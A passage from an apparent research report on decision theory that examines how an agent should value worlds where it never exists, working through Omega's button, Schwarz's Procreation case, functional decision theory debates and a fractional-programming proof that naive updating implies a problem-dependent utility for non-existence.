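A commenter tried to combine the two, with an agent that averages over all the people it might be. While it doesn't know its name, this agent gives heads and tails equal weight and pays at most 50p for a coupon. If it learns that it is Jack, or that it is Roger, half of the heads possibilities drop out and it will pay up to two thirds of a pound. So it turns down a coupon at 55p before learning its name, although it knows that it would want the coupon after learning either name. Armstrong argued that the agent has no utility function over worlds, because it values an even mixture of the two heads worlds differently from the average of their values. The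 agent has to be clear about which worlds C applies to before one can ask whether C is harmless.

The same commenter pointed out that C might not be arbitrary in general, because its value matters when a decision affects the probability that one exists. Armstrong agreed, but added that C's value made no difference in his examples.

The utility of non-existence, C, matters if the machine is changed slightly. Suppose that on heads it predicts whether Jack would buy the coupon, creates him if he would and Roger if he wouldn't, and is always right. Buying scores ½ · (−x) + ½ · (1 − x) = ½ − x, and refusing scores ½C, so Jack would pay at most (1 − C)/2. If C is 0, he pays up to 50p. If C is −2, which makes existing with no gain or loss worth £2 more than not existing, he pays up to £1.50 for a coupon that returns at most £1.

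### Savage's condition

The idea that worlds outside one's evidence can be assigned any value is older than these puzzles, and Savage's theory contains a precise version of it. His axiom P2 applies to two bets that pay the same as each other whenever some event E does not happen. It requires a preference between them to depend only on what they pay if E happens, so the preference must stay the same if the payoffs they share outside E are replaced with any other shared payoffs. This allowed Savage to speak of preferring one bet to another *given* E without specifying what happens otherwise.

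Let E be the event that the deciding observer exists. We can then assign any shared payoff, including zero, to the worlds outside E, so P2 appears to permit the indifference rule's zero.

But P2 is plausible only if the bets don't affect E. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) gives the example of a manager who chooses between two bets on whether her employee gets a promotion, which she herself decides. Both bets pay $100 if the employee isn't promoted. If the employee is promoted, the first pays $50 and the second pays nothing. She is indifferent between them because under either bet she will deny the promotion and collect $100. If the $100 is reduced to nothing, she prefers the first bet, because she can grant the promotion and collect $50. The payoff outside the event of promotion has changed her preference, just as k can when a policy affects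 the agent's existence.

Baccelli also gives a case in which the preference reverses completely. A second promotion, in another department, has a probability of ½, which the manager can't influence. The averages here treat utility as money.

| Bet | Other promoted, hers promoted | Other promoted, hers not | Other not, hers promoted | Other not, hers not | Her best course | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
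| A | $50 | $0 | $40 | $30 | promote | $45 |
| B | $0 | $50 | $40 | $30 | don't | $40 |
| A′ | $50 | $0 | $10 | $100 | don't | $50 |
| B′ | $0 | $50 | $10 | $100 | don't | $75 |

A and B have different payoffs only if the other employee gets the promotion, and in that case A′ has the same payoff as A, and B′ the same as B. P2 therefore requires her to rank A′ and B′ in the same order as A and B, but she prefers A to B and B′ to A′.

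In this case the probability of the event is fixed, so a constant M would not have been enough to protect the ranking. The problem is that the payoffs outside the event vary with something she controls. If the bets paid one flat sum whenever the other employee missed out, the size of that sum would not affect the ranking. So step 2 of the argument, which assigns a single value to all worlds without the observer, matters as much as the fixed existence probability.

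Baccelli quotes the philosopher James Joyce's 1999 view that Savage's framework makes sense only if the probabilities of the states don't depend on the agent's choice. Baccelli thinks this goes too far. One can still use Savage's states, bets and payoffs to describe the manager as someone who evaluates each bet by the best probabilities she can bring about, but one has to give up P2.

### A separate constant for each state

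Economists have studied the same problem as state-dependent utility, in which the value of a payoff can depend on which state of the world occurs. The agent's score for a bet f is then the sum, over all states s, of p(s) · uₛ(f(s)), where each state s has its own utility function uₛ.

Adding a different constant dₛ to the function for each state s changes the score of every bet by the sum of p(s) · dₛ. This sum is the same for all bets, because a bet determines what the agent receives in each state but not how probable the state is. Choices between bets therefore cannot reveal the constants. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, calls this kind of representation "jointly cardinal", meaning that its parts must share a unit but each can have its own zero.

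A partial shift is the special case in which dₛ is c in the states that contain the agent and 0 in the others, so this theory permits it. An economist loses nothing by writing zero for the states without the agent, provided that the agent can't make those states more or less likely.

Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, drops that proviso. He imagines an archer with a real chance of winning an Olympic event, who doesn't mind whether a $100 prize depends on his winning, on his losing or on a coin toss. The archer might not be indifferent if the prize were $100,000. Winning the event might change his life and therefore his attitude to wealth, or he might aim to miss if the prize were for losing. Drèze calls the second possibility *moral hazard*, a term from insurance, where a policy worth more than the house can lead its owner to be careless or even to burn it down. He includes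 the agent's own survival over some period among the events that the agent's hidden conduct can influence.

Drèze detects moral hazard by letting a coin toss decide whether the archer gets the prize for winning or for losing, and asking whether he cares when the coin is tossed. If he insists on a toss before the contest, he presumably plans to try to win or lose depending on the result. The standard theory of Anscombe and Aumann requires him to be indifferent to the timing. Drèze requires only that he never prefer the later toss, and proves that such an agent, if it also meets the usual conditions, behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and judged each bet by the most favourable of them.

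An archer with this power can reveal how the levels of his utility compare in two different states, which a bettor without it can't. If somebody promises him $100,000 for losing and he still does his best to win, winning must be worth more to him than the $100,000.

Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, state that choices determine the utilities to the same extent as they determine the probabilities, and that they determine the probabilities completely if the set is "full-dimensional". One can check this directly for the constants. Suppose that adding dₛ in each state s leaves all the gaps between scores unchanged, whichever probabilities the agent brings about. Then the sum of p(s) · dₛ must be the same number t for every p in the set, so the sum of p(s) · (dₛ − t) is zero for every p in the set. If the set contains as many linearly independent lists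 of probabilities as there are states, every dₛ must equal t, so the only freedom left is to add the same constant in every state.

With just two states, existing and not existing, the lists are (M(π₁), 1 − M(π₁)) and (M(π₂), 1 − M(π₂)). They are linearly independent exactly when M(π₁) and M(π₂) differ. So choices can determine the utility of non-existence in the same cases where setting it to zero can do harm. The archer influences the result with his bow, while an agent in Fallenstein's cases influences its existence through Omega's prediction, but this difference doesn't affect the algebra.

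With more than two states, some influence over the probability of each state isn't enough to fix their relative utilities. Drèze and Rustichini later wrote that it was, but Baccelli corrects them with a three-state example. The agent can change the probability of every state, but the first and third are always equally likely. Adding 5 to its utility in the first state and subtracting 5 from its utility in the third therefore changes none of its choices.

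### Agents with more than one prior

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that the constants can also matter when a set of probabilities represents the agent's uncertainty instead of her influence, as in theories where a cautious agent judges each option by the least favourable prior. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, gives the example of an insurance buyer who has no idea how likely an injury is and looks only at the worst case. She gains nothing by being better off in one state than in the other, so she buys cover until both are equally good. Her purchase therefore reveals which level of wealth when injured is as good for her as a given level when healthy. Mononen also shows that in a broader family of cautious theories, the constant for each state can again be set independently, and choices reveal only utility differences within each state.

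The test based on M therefore holds for agents with a single prior, like all of Fallenstein's. Suppose instead that an agent thinks its probability of existing is either 0.8 or 0.2, whatever it does, and judges policies by the worse case. If the agent exists, the first policy gives it a utility of 4, while the second gives it an average of 3.75 under the first prior and 5.5 under the second. With non-existence at zero, the first policy scores 3.2 or 0.8 and the second scores 3 or 1.1, so the agent chooses the second because its worst case is better. Subtracting 20 from every outcome in which the agent exists changes the scores to −12.8 or −3.2 for the first policy and −13 or −2.9 for the second, so the agent now chooses the first. Its choice changes even though neither policy affects whether it exists, because the shift makes existing worse than not existing, and the worse case is now the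 prior that makes existence more likely.

### Payoffs that reach nobody

Karni's work puts the utility levels of different states on one scale without relying on caution. In Karni (2005), *Subjective Expected Utility Theory without States of the World*, the agent's actions affect how likely various effects are, such as states of health, and its utility for combinations of wealth and effect has a single free constant. In the 2008 theory, Karni compares the levels using "constant utility bets", whose payments exactly offset how good or bad each effect is in itself. Someone holding such a bet is indifferent to which effect occurs, so new information about the effects doesn't change how they rank the available actions. Karni notes that such bets may not exist, since there may be no amount of money that makes up for a bad enough effect.

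Non-existence fits this method badly. Karni assumes that, before any new information arrives, the agent cares how much the bet pays under every effect. Someone buying life insurance can meet that condition even for their own death, because they care what their family receives, but an agent that assigns the same utility to all worlds without itself can't. Savage would call those worlds *null*, meaning that changing the payoffs in them never affects a preference. The term also covers worlds the agent considers impossible. As long as M is fixed, the agent's bets can't show whether it has ruled out the worlds without itself or merely doesn't care what happens in them.

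Its constant can still affect choices that change M. In the altered incubator, Jack's highest price was (1 − C)/2, so anyone who learns that he would pay at most £1.50 can infer that his C is −2.

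## The agent that decides whether it will exist

The altered incubator creates somebody if the coin lands heads, whatever Jack's policy is. In the button problem that Fallenstein used against the indifference rule, Omega creates the agent if it predicts that the agent will press the button, and otherwise creates no one.

Suppose Omega never errs. If the agent's policy is to press the button, its existence probability M is 1 and the world has some utility u. If its policy is not to press it, M is 0 and the world has utility k, the utility of non-existence.

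Under the indifference rule, pressing the button scores u and not pressing scores 0, so the agent presses exactly when u is above 0. If it rates the world in which it presses at 5, it presses. If its designer then subtracts 6 from every value of the utility function, which normally makes no difference, the same world scores −1 and the agent does not press.

The updateless rule compares u with k. Subtracting 6 lowers both by the same amount, so the choice stays the same, but the agent needs an actual value for the world without it. Naive updating assigns no score to leaving, because its formula comes to 0/0.

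### A predictor that sometimes errs

Now suppose Omega errs 1% of the time, whatever the agent's policy. The agent cares only about its own life, which is worth 10 if it presses and 11 if it doesn't.

| World | Prior probability | If the policy is to press | If the policy is to leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega right | 0.99 | agent exists, utility 10 | no agent, utility k |
| Omega wrong | 0.01 | no agent, utility k | agent exists, utility 11 |

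All three rules can now score both policies:

| Rule | Pressing | Leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 9.9 | 0.11 | press |
| Naive updating | 9.9 / 0.99 = 10 | 0.11 / 0.01 = 11 | leave |
| Updateless | 9.9 + 0.01k | 0.11 + 0.99k | press if k is below about 9.99 |

The break-even value is 9.79 / 0.98, or about 9.99. This is slightly below 10, the value of the presser's life, because an agent that would not press the button still has a small chance of a life worth 11.

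More generally, if Omega errs with probability ε, and life is worth a after pressing and b otherwise, an updateless agent presses when

(1 − ε) · (a − k) > ε · (b − k).

If Omega errs 1% of the time, the agent should press as long as a presser's life exceeds the value of non-existence, k, by more than 1/99 of the amount by which a non-presser's life does. With k at 0, the agent would press even if life afterwards were worth 0.12 instead of 10. The less accurate Omega is, the less the agent should sacrifice by pressing. If Omega errs 40% of the time, the agent should give up at most a third of what its life is worth above k, and if Omega is right only half the time, the agent should give up nothing.

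Subtracting 20 from the two life values makes them −10 and −9. Under the indifference rule, pressing is now worth −9.9 and leaving −0.09, so the agent switches to leaving the button alone. An agent that updates naively compares −10 with −9 and still leaves the button alone, by the same margin of one point. If k was 0, a full shift lowers it to −20 and the updateless agent still presses. A partial shift leaves k at 0, so the agent now considers either life worse than non-existence and leaves the button alone.

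Naive updating is immune to the additive constant and doesn't give up a point of utility for nothing, but it compares 10 with 11 at every error rate above zero. It therefore recommends not pressing even if Omega errs only once in a trillion, which leaves the agent one chance in a trillion of existing. Suppose Omega errs 1% of the time and considers 10,000 designs for agents that would press and 10,000 for agents that wouldn't. It builds about 9,900 of the first kind, with lives worth 10, and about 100 of the second kind, with lives worth 11. Naive updating ranks the second kind higher because those who exist have slightly better lives, and it gives no weight to how few of them there are.

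### Prometheus and his blueprints

*You're in Newcomb's Box*, a LessWrong post from early 2011, had already described an agent in this position. Omega shows a person two boxes, each containing $100, and lets them take both or only Box B. It then reveals that a god called Prometheus created this person from a set of blueprints for human embryos. Prometheus used only the blueprints of people he predicted would take Box B alone, and his predictions were very accurate but not perfect. Taking only Box B is equivalent to pressing the button, and it costs the person $100.

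The post distinguishes ceasing to exist from never having existed. Prometheus does nothing to a person who takes both boxes, so only never having existed is at stake. Someone can be terrified of death and still think a world in which they were never born would be no worse than this one. For that person, k equals the value of their life, and they should take the extra $100. The writer preferred a universe in which they existed, and suspected that most people do too.

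A commenter proposed a harsher version, in which Prometheus creates only people who would choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. The commenter would take the money, even if 10,000 people chose mutilation for every one like him. The updateless calculation supports his choice if a mutilated life is no better than not existing. If such a life is much better than not existing, the calculation favors mutilation, because taking the money trades a near-certainty of that life for a tiny chance of being rich and unharmed.

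The second half of the post replaces Prometheus with natural selection. People exist because their ancestors reproduced, so anyone who would take one box for Prometheus should apparently have as many children as possible, by whatever means. The post advises weighing a reduced chance of having existed against everything else one values, and letting it override the rest only if never having existed is infinitely bad. Its author found the conclusion repugnant and asked readers to refute it.

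They did so fairly easily. Natural selection doesn't involve predictions about anyone. People alive today descend from those who reproduced, but having no children doesn't make a person less likely to have been born. Another reader observed that nobody's ancestors had heard of this argument, so their choices didn't result from the same reasoning. However, one commenter suggested that a person's parents might have made a similar decision for similar reasons, which would be much closer to Newcomb's problem.

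### Procreation

A later case against functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, uses such a parent. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that the theory treats an agent as one instance of a decision algorithm. The agent asks what would happen if the algorithm gave a different output, assuming that the output would change in every instance. If a man's father ran the same algorithm on the same problem, the father's decision counts as one of those instances, even though he made it decades ago.

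*On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz's published referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, describes a case called Procreation. A man wonders whether to have children. He knows children would make his life miserable, but he highly values existing, even miserably. He has reason to believe his father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended staying childless, there is a significant probability that he would never have been born, so it recommends having children. Causal decision theory treats his birth as settled, so a man who follows it stays childless and has a much better life.

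*Defending Functional Decision Theory* values the son's life at $1,000,000 without children and $100,000 with them. The son exists with probability 0.99 if the theory recommends having children and 0.01 if it doesn't. Having children then has an expected value of 0.99 · 100,000 = $99,000, and staying childless has an expected value of 0.01 · 1,000,000 = $10,000.

Both scores leave out the worlds in which the son was never born, which amounts to setting k to zero. With k put back in, they are

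- having children: 99,000 + 0.01k
- staying childless: 10,000 + 0.99k

Having children is better only if k is below about $90,816, which means the miserable life must be worth at least about $9,184 more than never having existed. Schwarz's description of the case meets this condition, since the man values even a miserable existence highly, but the numbers alone don't guarantee it. We could equally record the happy life as $450,000 and the miserable one as −$450,000, which keeps them $900,000 apart, and a negative number seems natural for misery. If k stays at zero, having children now scores −$445,500 and staying childless scores $4,500, so the recommendation reverses.

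The probability matters as well. Schwarz claims only that the father *may* have faced the choice. Suppose that with probability q he did, and decided as his son does, and that otherwise he had a child for some unrelated reason. On the original scale, having children is then worth $100,000 for certain, while staying childless is worth (1 − q) · 1,000,000 + q · k. If k is zero, having children is better only if q is above 90%. At even odds, k would have to be below −$800,000, which makes the gap between never existing and the miserable life larger than the gap between the miserable life and the happy one. So a "significant probability" of not existing isn't enough by itself to make functional decision theory recommend misery. The man must also strongly prefer a miserable life to never existing.

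Some readers thought the case was incoherent. One commenter argued in 2019 that it leads to a regress. If every generation faced this choice and followed the theory, each man had children because his own existence depended on it. But the first man in the line had no such reason, so he would have stayed childless and none of the others would exist. Another commenter objected in 2022 that the two men faced different problems, because the father's existence didn't depend on his choice in the way the son's does. Schwarz answered that the son only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. That seems to answer the regress, because a line of descent can begin with someone who had children for other reasons. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because the more the two problems differ, the less the son can infer about his father's reasoning from his own.

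### Is the comparison fair?

*Defending Functional Decision Theory* accepts that the theory's followers have worse lives in Procreation, but attributes this to the set-up. The father follows functional decision theory whatever the son follows, so a son who uses the same theory risks his existence by staying childless, while a son who uses causal decision theory doesn't. The results would be reversed if the father used causal decision theory. A son following functional decision theory would then stay childless and happy. A son following causal decision theory would choose to stay childless, as would his father, so the son would almost certainly never be born.

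The post then describes a version called Procreation\*, in which the father followed the same decision procedure as the son, whatever it is. Followers of functional decision theory have children and live miserably, while followers of causal decision theory don't have children and almost certainly don't exist. The post counts this as a win for functional decision theory.

Functional decision theory wins if k, the utility of never having existed, is low enough. At k = 0, having children scores $99,000 and staying childless scores $10,000, as before. If k is $200,000, which makes never having existed better than the miserable life, having children scores $101,000 and staying childless scores $208,000. Functional decision theory would then recommend staying childless too, so it wouldn't lose. But causal decision theory recommends staying childless at every value of k, even though k determines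 whether that advice is good.

The win also depends on whom one counts. Out of 10,000 possible sons of each kind, about 9,900 of those who would have children exist, compared with about 100 of those who wouldn't, but those 100 are ten times as well off. Anyone who compares only the sons who exist will therefore conclude that causal decision theory does better in Procreation\*. This is the comparison naive updating uses, with a score of $1,000,000 for the sons who wouldn't have children and $100,000 for those who would.

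Two bloggers, omnizoid and Heighn, debated the original case. omnizoid had suggested that followers of functional decision theory could do better by following causal decision theory. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, replied that this isn't an option, because the son chooses only whether to have children. omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, maintained that people who take the causal advice do better, and argued that rational people sometimes do worse anyway. For example, a theory wouldn't be refuted if a demon gave a billion dollars to everyone who followed a rival theory.

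A commenter answered with a test from Yudkowsky's earlier work: the payoff must depend only on what the agent chooses, not on the theory behind the choice. Newcomb's problem passes because the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes, while the demon's problem fails because the demon rewards the theory itself. Procreation also fails, since two sons who both stay childless can have very different chances of existing. Procreation\* passes because any two sons who make the same choice have the same chance of existing.

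Changing the father's theory, however, doesn't answer Schwarz's main complaint. Schwarz is willing to credit an agent with the consequences of its disposition, at least when asking which kind of agent an engineer should build. But in Procreation, the son's disposition has no consequences for his father. If an engineer made the son want children, the father's decision would stay the same, and this is also true in Procreation\*.

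Omega's button is a clearer case in this respect because Omega bases its prediction on the agent's design. An engineer who changes the design therefore also changes the prediction, and with it the chance that Omega creates the agent. Even on Schwarz's terms, an engineer who wants the agent to exist has a reason to design it to press the button, but this doesn't settle whether the agent itself has a reason to press it.

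### "You already exist"

omnizoid put the obvious objection with a more gruesome version of the button. A nearly perfect predictor creates only people who it predicts will cut off their own legs once they exist, and nobody benefits from their doing so. Heighn added the ranking that the case needs: existing with legs is better than existing without them, which is better than not existing. According to omnizoid, a person in this position has no reason to reach for the saw. Whatever they do now, the chance that they won't exist is zero, so they would be giving up their legs for something they already have.

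Schwarz had taken the same position in 2020, in reply to a defence of functional decision theory. According to that defence, a person facing blackmail might be only a hypothetical version of themselves. Schwarz was sure of being the real version, and equally sure that no action could change that.

In *The omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 5*, Heighn replied that the person decides more than once. If the predictor runs the person's decision procedure to make the prediction, the decision also takes place in the predictor's head, before the person exists. A commenter on omnizoid's post thought that this was the real disagreement. Omnizoid's argument works if the person can be certain that they exist in the outside world, but fails if they could be part of the predictor's simulation.

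Fallenstein's Omega doesn't simulate anyone, so the agent in front of the button is right to think it is real. Heighn's reply therefore has to rest on logic, since no simulated copy is also making the decision. As with the l-zombies, if the agent reasons "I already exist, so I may as well keep the extra point", its design contained that reasoning all along, and Omega very probably didn't choose that design.

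The objection is still correct about cause and effect. An agent that doesn't press the button doesn't fade away. With a 1% error rate, such an agent is one of Omega's mistakes, and it keeps its extra point. The objection needs a predictor that can be wrong, so it doesn't work with a perfect Omega. In the comments on *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, someone objected to Procreation\* that the son already exists. The reply was that if he exists and always decides as his father did, he will have children, and there isn't much of a decision left to make.

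omnizoid doesn't deny that the leg-cutters do better on average, since far more of them get to exist. On omnizoid's view, that makes them the kind of agent one should want to be, and it can still be irrational to act as they do. Heighn considers these the same question, because the only way to be an agent that does something is to do it.

In most predictor puzzles, one can ask what the agent would have committed to beforehand. omnizoid noticed that this doesn't work here. In one such puzzle, a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if he predicts that the hitchhiker will pay him in town. The hitchhiker can resolve to pay before the rescue, but the person with the saw couldn't resolve anything before the prediction because they didn't exist yet. So the test that counted against pressing the red button in 2100 can't be applied to this agent. One could apply it to an engineer or a parent,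 but then the calculation would use the utility they assign to the agent's non-existence.

An agent can avoid this difficulty by asking which world it prefers instead of what it would have promised. If it prefers a world where it exists and the button is pressed to a world where it doesn't exist, then pressing is the better policy by its own preferences, judged from the prior. The updateless rule doesn't require the missing agent to be worse off, only that the agent making the choice cares which of the two worlds is real. This answers a commenter on the Prometheus problem who complained that any bet involving threats to people who don't exist is "a sucker's bait", because one can't punish them.

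Someone who already exists may well not care. The commenter who objected to Procreation\* suggested that the remaining uncertainty is about how many branches of the world one exists in, and that how much this matters is arguably a question of preference. On that view, it isn't clear what it would mean for one theory to beat the other. This seems about right. Pressing doesn't benefit an agent that already exists, and omnizoid's objection is decisive for an agent that cares only about what happens from now on. The objection is much weaker against an agent whose utility function covers whole worlds, including those in which it was never made.

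### Preferring to have been born

Choices like these might reveal an agent's view of its own non-existence. The suggestion came up in a LessWrong discussion of whether it is good for more people to exist. One participant couldn't say whether existing was better for them, even on purely selfish grounds. They usually judged a situation by whether it would bring them pleasure or misery, and non-existence brings neither.

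Another commenter proposed a test for agents that follow timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. The tester convinces the agent that its creator made it because the creator expected it to make paperclips. If the agent then makes paperclips, it prefers to have been born. The commenter added that a causal decision theorist has nothing one could call such a preference.

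With the button, the test can measure k. If an updateless agent presses when life is worth 10 afterwards and 11 otherwise, this shows only that its k is below 9.99. But Omega could lower the value of life after pressing until the agent is indifferent between pressing and not pressing. If this happens at 5, the two options have equal scores, so 0.99 · 5 + 0.01k = 0.01 · 11 + 0.99k, and k is about 4.94.

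The test assumes that the agent follows a rule under which its choice counts towards whether it exists. Causal decision theorists and naive updaters leave the button alone whether k is −1,000 or 1,000, so their refusal isn't evidence that they are indifferent to having been born. The remark about causal decision theorists therefore goes a little too far, because they can have the preference even though this test can't detect it. The agent also has to believe the story about its origins, and the experimenter needs to know how reliable the agent thinks the predictor is. If the agent thinks that Omega errs 40% of the time, indifference at 5 implies a k of −7, because the same sacrifice then raises the chance of existing by much less.

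The agent's choice also depends on what the world would have been like without it. An agent that likes paperclips will make them in any case. One that wants to help people may press the button for their sake rather than its own, because it expects to do some good. If the creator would have made somebody else instead, the choice shows how the agent compares itself with the replacement. In all these cases, k measures how much the agent values a whole world, so the experimenter can't assume that the agent's own life accounts for the difference.

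In the comments on *You're in Newcomb's Box*, its author saw a practical use for such a preference, saying the argument suggests "a truly marvelous hack" for building an AI that wants to fulfil its creators' intentions. The AI would need to value having been built and to believe that its creators built it because they expected it to obey. How much it would give up to obey would then depend on its k. If it followed the indifference rule, that amount would depend on where its programmers happened to put the zero of its utility function.

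## What updating on evidence requires

Fallenstein saw two possible reasons for an agent to follow the indifference rule. The agent might not care what happens in worlds where it doesn't exist, in which case the rule describes its preferences. Or it might care about those worlds but use the rule as a mathematical device, because giving them all the same score has the same effect as excluding them by updating.

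The additive constant is a problem for anyone who uses the indifference rule as a device. Updating uses only probabilities, so it assigns no utility to worlds that the evidence rules out. The indifference rule does assign one, k, and its value can determine whether an agent presses Omega's button. If the rule only stands in for updating, something about updating should fix k, but Fallenstein could find nothing that did. Fallenstein recognised the idea that not existing could be good or bad, but as an idea about what people want, so it can't help someone who uses the rule only as a device.

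Fallenstein knew of no way to update in problems with predictors other than naive updating, the indifference rule and the ad hoc patch. He provisionally concluded that one should stop trying to update and use the updateless rule.

### Four ideas about updating

"Ordinary ideas about updating" is vague, and at least four of them matter here:

1. Excluded worlds drop out. Once the evidence has ruled out a world, an agent needs no number for how good that world is.
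2. Adding a constant to every utility changes nothing.
3. Updating agrees with the best advance plan in ordinary cases, where the choice affects neither which worlds contain the observer nor what happens in the worlds that don't.
4. Nobody can choose what their evidence shows. If a fact doesn't depend on a person's choice, its probability shouldn't depend on which option the person is considering.

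Fallenstein's three rules compare with them as follows:

| | Updateless | Naive updating | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded worlds need no number | only in ordinary cases | yes | only if M is the same for every policy |
| A constant changes nothing | yes | yes | only if M is the same for every policy |
| Agrees with the best advance plan in ordinary cases | yes | yes | yes |
| Nobody can choose what their evidence shows | yes | no | yes in its probabilities, no in its advice |

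The split entry in the last row comes from cases like the red button, which the indifference rule recommends pressing even though it leaves every probability unchanged.

At least one of these ideas has to be abandoned, but everyday experience gives little guidance about which, because in ordinary cases every entry would be "yes". Once the share-trading agent has received the message demanding $100 million, it is certain to lose $100 million if it would pay and $150 million if it would refuse. If worlds without the message need no number, only these two losses are left to compare. An agent whose rule is to prefer the smaller certain loss will then pay, as though paying could prevent the scandal. So for an agent that chooses among policies in this way, the idea that excluded worlds drop out conflicts with the idea that nobody can choose what their evidence shows.

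Causal decision theory is consistent with all four ideas, because an agent following it updates once and then treats the prediction as fixed. Someone content to follow it and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem doesn't need k. The conflict arises only for agents that consider how a predictor responds to their policy.

### No fixed number works

The derivation below shows that no value of k makes the indifference rule agree with naive updating in every problem. Fallenstein didn't consider this question, and the derivation is new to this report.

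Both rules use only two facts about a policy: its existence probability M, and the average utility v that the agent can expect if it exists. A policy can therefore be written as (M, v). Naive updating ranks policies by v alone. The indifference rule, with non-existence valued at k, gives a policy the score

M · v + (1 − M) · k.

Suppose Omega will certainly create an agent if it predicts that the agent will press a button, and will otherwise toss a coin to decide. Life is worth 10 to an agent that presses and 11 to one that doesn't, so pressing is the policy (1, 10) and not pressing is (0.5, 11). An agent that updates naively won't press. An agent that follows the indifference rule will make the same choice only if 5.5 + 0.5k is more than 10, so k must be above 9.

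Suppose the arrangement is the same, but life is worth 6 after pressing and 5 otherwise. The policies are then (1, 6) and (0.5, 5), and naive updating recommends pressing. The indifference rule gives the same recommendation only if 6 is more than 2.5 + 0.5k, which requires k to be below 7. The previous case required k to be above 9, so no value of k works for both.

These examples generalize to any k. Take the policies (1, k + 1) and (0.1, k + 2). Under naive updating, the second is better because its average is higher. The first is better under the indifference rule, since it scores k + 1 and the second scores only k + 0.2.

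### The number that naive updating behaves as if it had

If k may change from problem to problem, setting it equal to V, the highest v that any available policy offers, always works. Leaving out the constant at the front, each policy then scores M · (v − V). Since v is never above V, no score can be above zero, and a policy scores zero only if its v equals V. The indifference rule therefore picks the policy that naive updating picks. So naive updating behaves as if not existing were exactly as good as the best life the agent could expect, given that it exists. V is 11 in the first example and 6 in the second.

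This result is an instance of a theorem from fractional programming, the study of how to maximise or minimise ratios, such as an investment's return divided by its risk. Naive updating maximises the ratio E[u · m] / E[m]. In 1967 Werner Dinkelbach published a method for such problems in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming*, building on a theorem by R. Jagannathan. *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems* (Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues, 1976) states the theorem in a form that fits this case: if g is always positive, the maximum of f/g equals λ exactly when the maximum of f − λg is zero. Here f is E[u · m], g is E[m], and λ is k.

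There is only one such λ. Since g is positive, raising λ lowers f − λg for every option, so the best available value of f − λg keeps falling as λ rises and can equal zero only once. *Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Bound-Constrained Quadratic Fractional Problems* (Locatelli, Piccialli and Sudoso, 2026) gives this argument for minimising a ratio, and it also works for maximising one.

Dinkelbach's method finds this λ by starting with a guess and correcting it. Applied to an agent with three policies, A = (1, 10), B = (0.5, 11) and C = (0.1, 12), it goes like this:

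| k | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.5 | 1.2 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | B |
| 11 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | C |
| 12 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | C |

The scores are M · (v − k), and each new k is the v of the best-scoring policy in the row above. An agent that values non-existence at 0 chooses certain existence. Once k reaches 12, the agent accepts a 90% chance of not existing for a slightly better life, as a naive updater would.

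So updating does imply a number, k, but one can't know it before solving the problem, because it is the score of the winning policy. It also depends on which policies are available. If policy C became unavailable, k would fall from 12 to 11, although non-existence would be unchanged. The utility of an outcome shouldn't depend on the options in this way. Fallenstein's complaint therefore holds up, with the qualification that updating does imply a number, though not a fixed one that could serve as the value of anything.

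The calculation also explains why naive updating is immune to the additive constant. Adding c to every utility raises V by c, so the implied k moves along with everything else. (The match covers only the best policy, not the whole ranking. With k at 12, a policy of (0.01, 0) would score −0.12 and come second, although naive updating puts it last.)

### Whether existing is evidence

One way to avoid the problem is to deny that an agent should treat its own existence as evidence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes two positions on a similar question in cosmology. On the first, reasoning has to start from the fact that observers exist, so the existence of life can't favour one theory over another. On the second, the existence of life is part of the data, and a theory that makes it extremely unlikely should lose credibility.

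If an agent takes its existence as given from the start, M is 1 for every policy that can be scored, and k makes no difference. But this doesn't help much with Omega's button, because not pressing it still can't be scored if Omega never errs.

*Your existence is informative* (Grace, 2012) defends using existence as evidence, and argues that "I exist" is more informative than "someone exists". Suppose there are two planets and four equally likely possibilities: life on both, life on the first only, life on the second only, and life on neither. Learning that some planet has life rules out only the last possibility, so the chance that both have life becomes 1/3. Someone who learns that their own planet has life can also rule out life on the other planet only, so the chance becomes 1/2.

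Grace argues that a critic can't remove the difference by defining "this planet", in every world with life, as a planet that has it. Under that definition, "this planet has life" would exclude only the lifeless world, but the observer could no longer be sure of standing on "this planet", so the extra information would still be there under another description. She also cites an argument by Bostrom about measurement. In a large enough universe, someone will misread a thermometer as 15 degrees whatever the true temperature is. If a chemist's reading of 15 degrees meant only that someone reads 15 degrees, it would be almost no evidence about the chemist's solution.

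Grace's argument supports defining m for a particular observer, as Fallenstein did. Her general principle, that evidence is what excludes possibilities, is close to the idea that excluded worlds drop out. But in her example nobody's policy affects which planets have life, so M is fixed and k can't affect any choice. She can therefore argue about what existence is evidence for without assigning a utility to existence.

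Specialists still disagree about how to do the calculation when there are many observers. According to the *self-indication assumption*, a theory gains support in proportion to how many observers would have one's evidence if the theory were true, which favours theories with enormous populations. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in some group, so only the share of that group with their evidence counts.

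Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, combine the two by asking how likely it is that a particular person, Alice, exists and that a random draw then selects her. Alice is Welsh and doesn't know whether Wales or the USA has more people. If each Welsh person has a tiny chance ε of being exactly like Alice, the probability of her evidence is

(Welsh population · ε) · 1 / (Welsh population + US population).

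This is proportional to the Welsh share of the total and does not otherwise depend on the total. If Alice initially considered every share equally likely, her probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

In Fallenstein's problem, each of these methods fills in m differently, and none of them contains a utility. Settling the dispute between them would improve the agent's beliefs about which world it is in, but it would not determine k.

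### Counting the same thing twice

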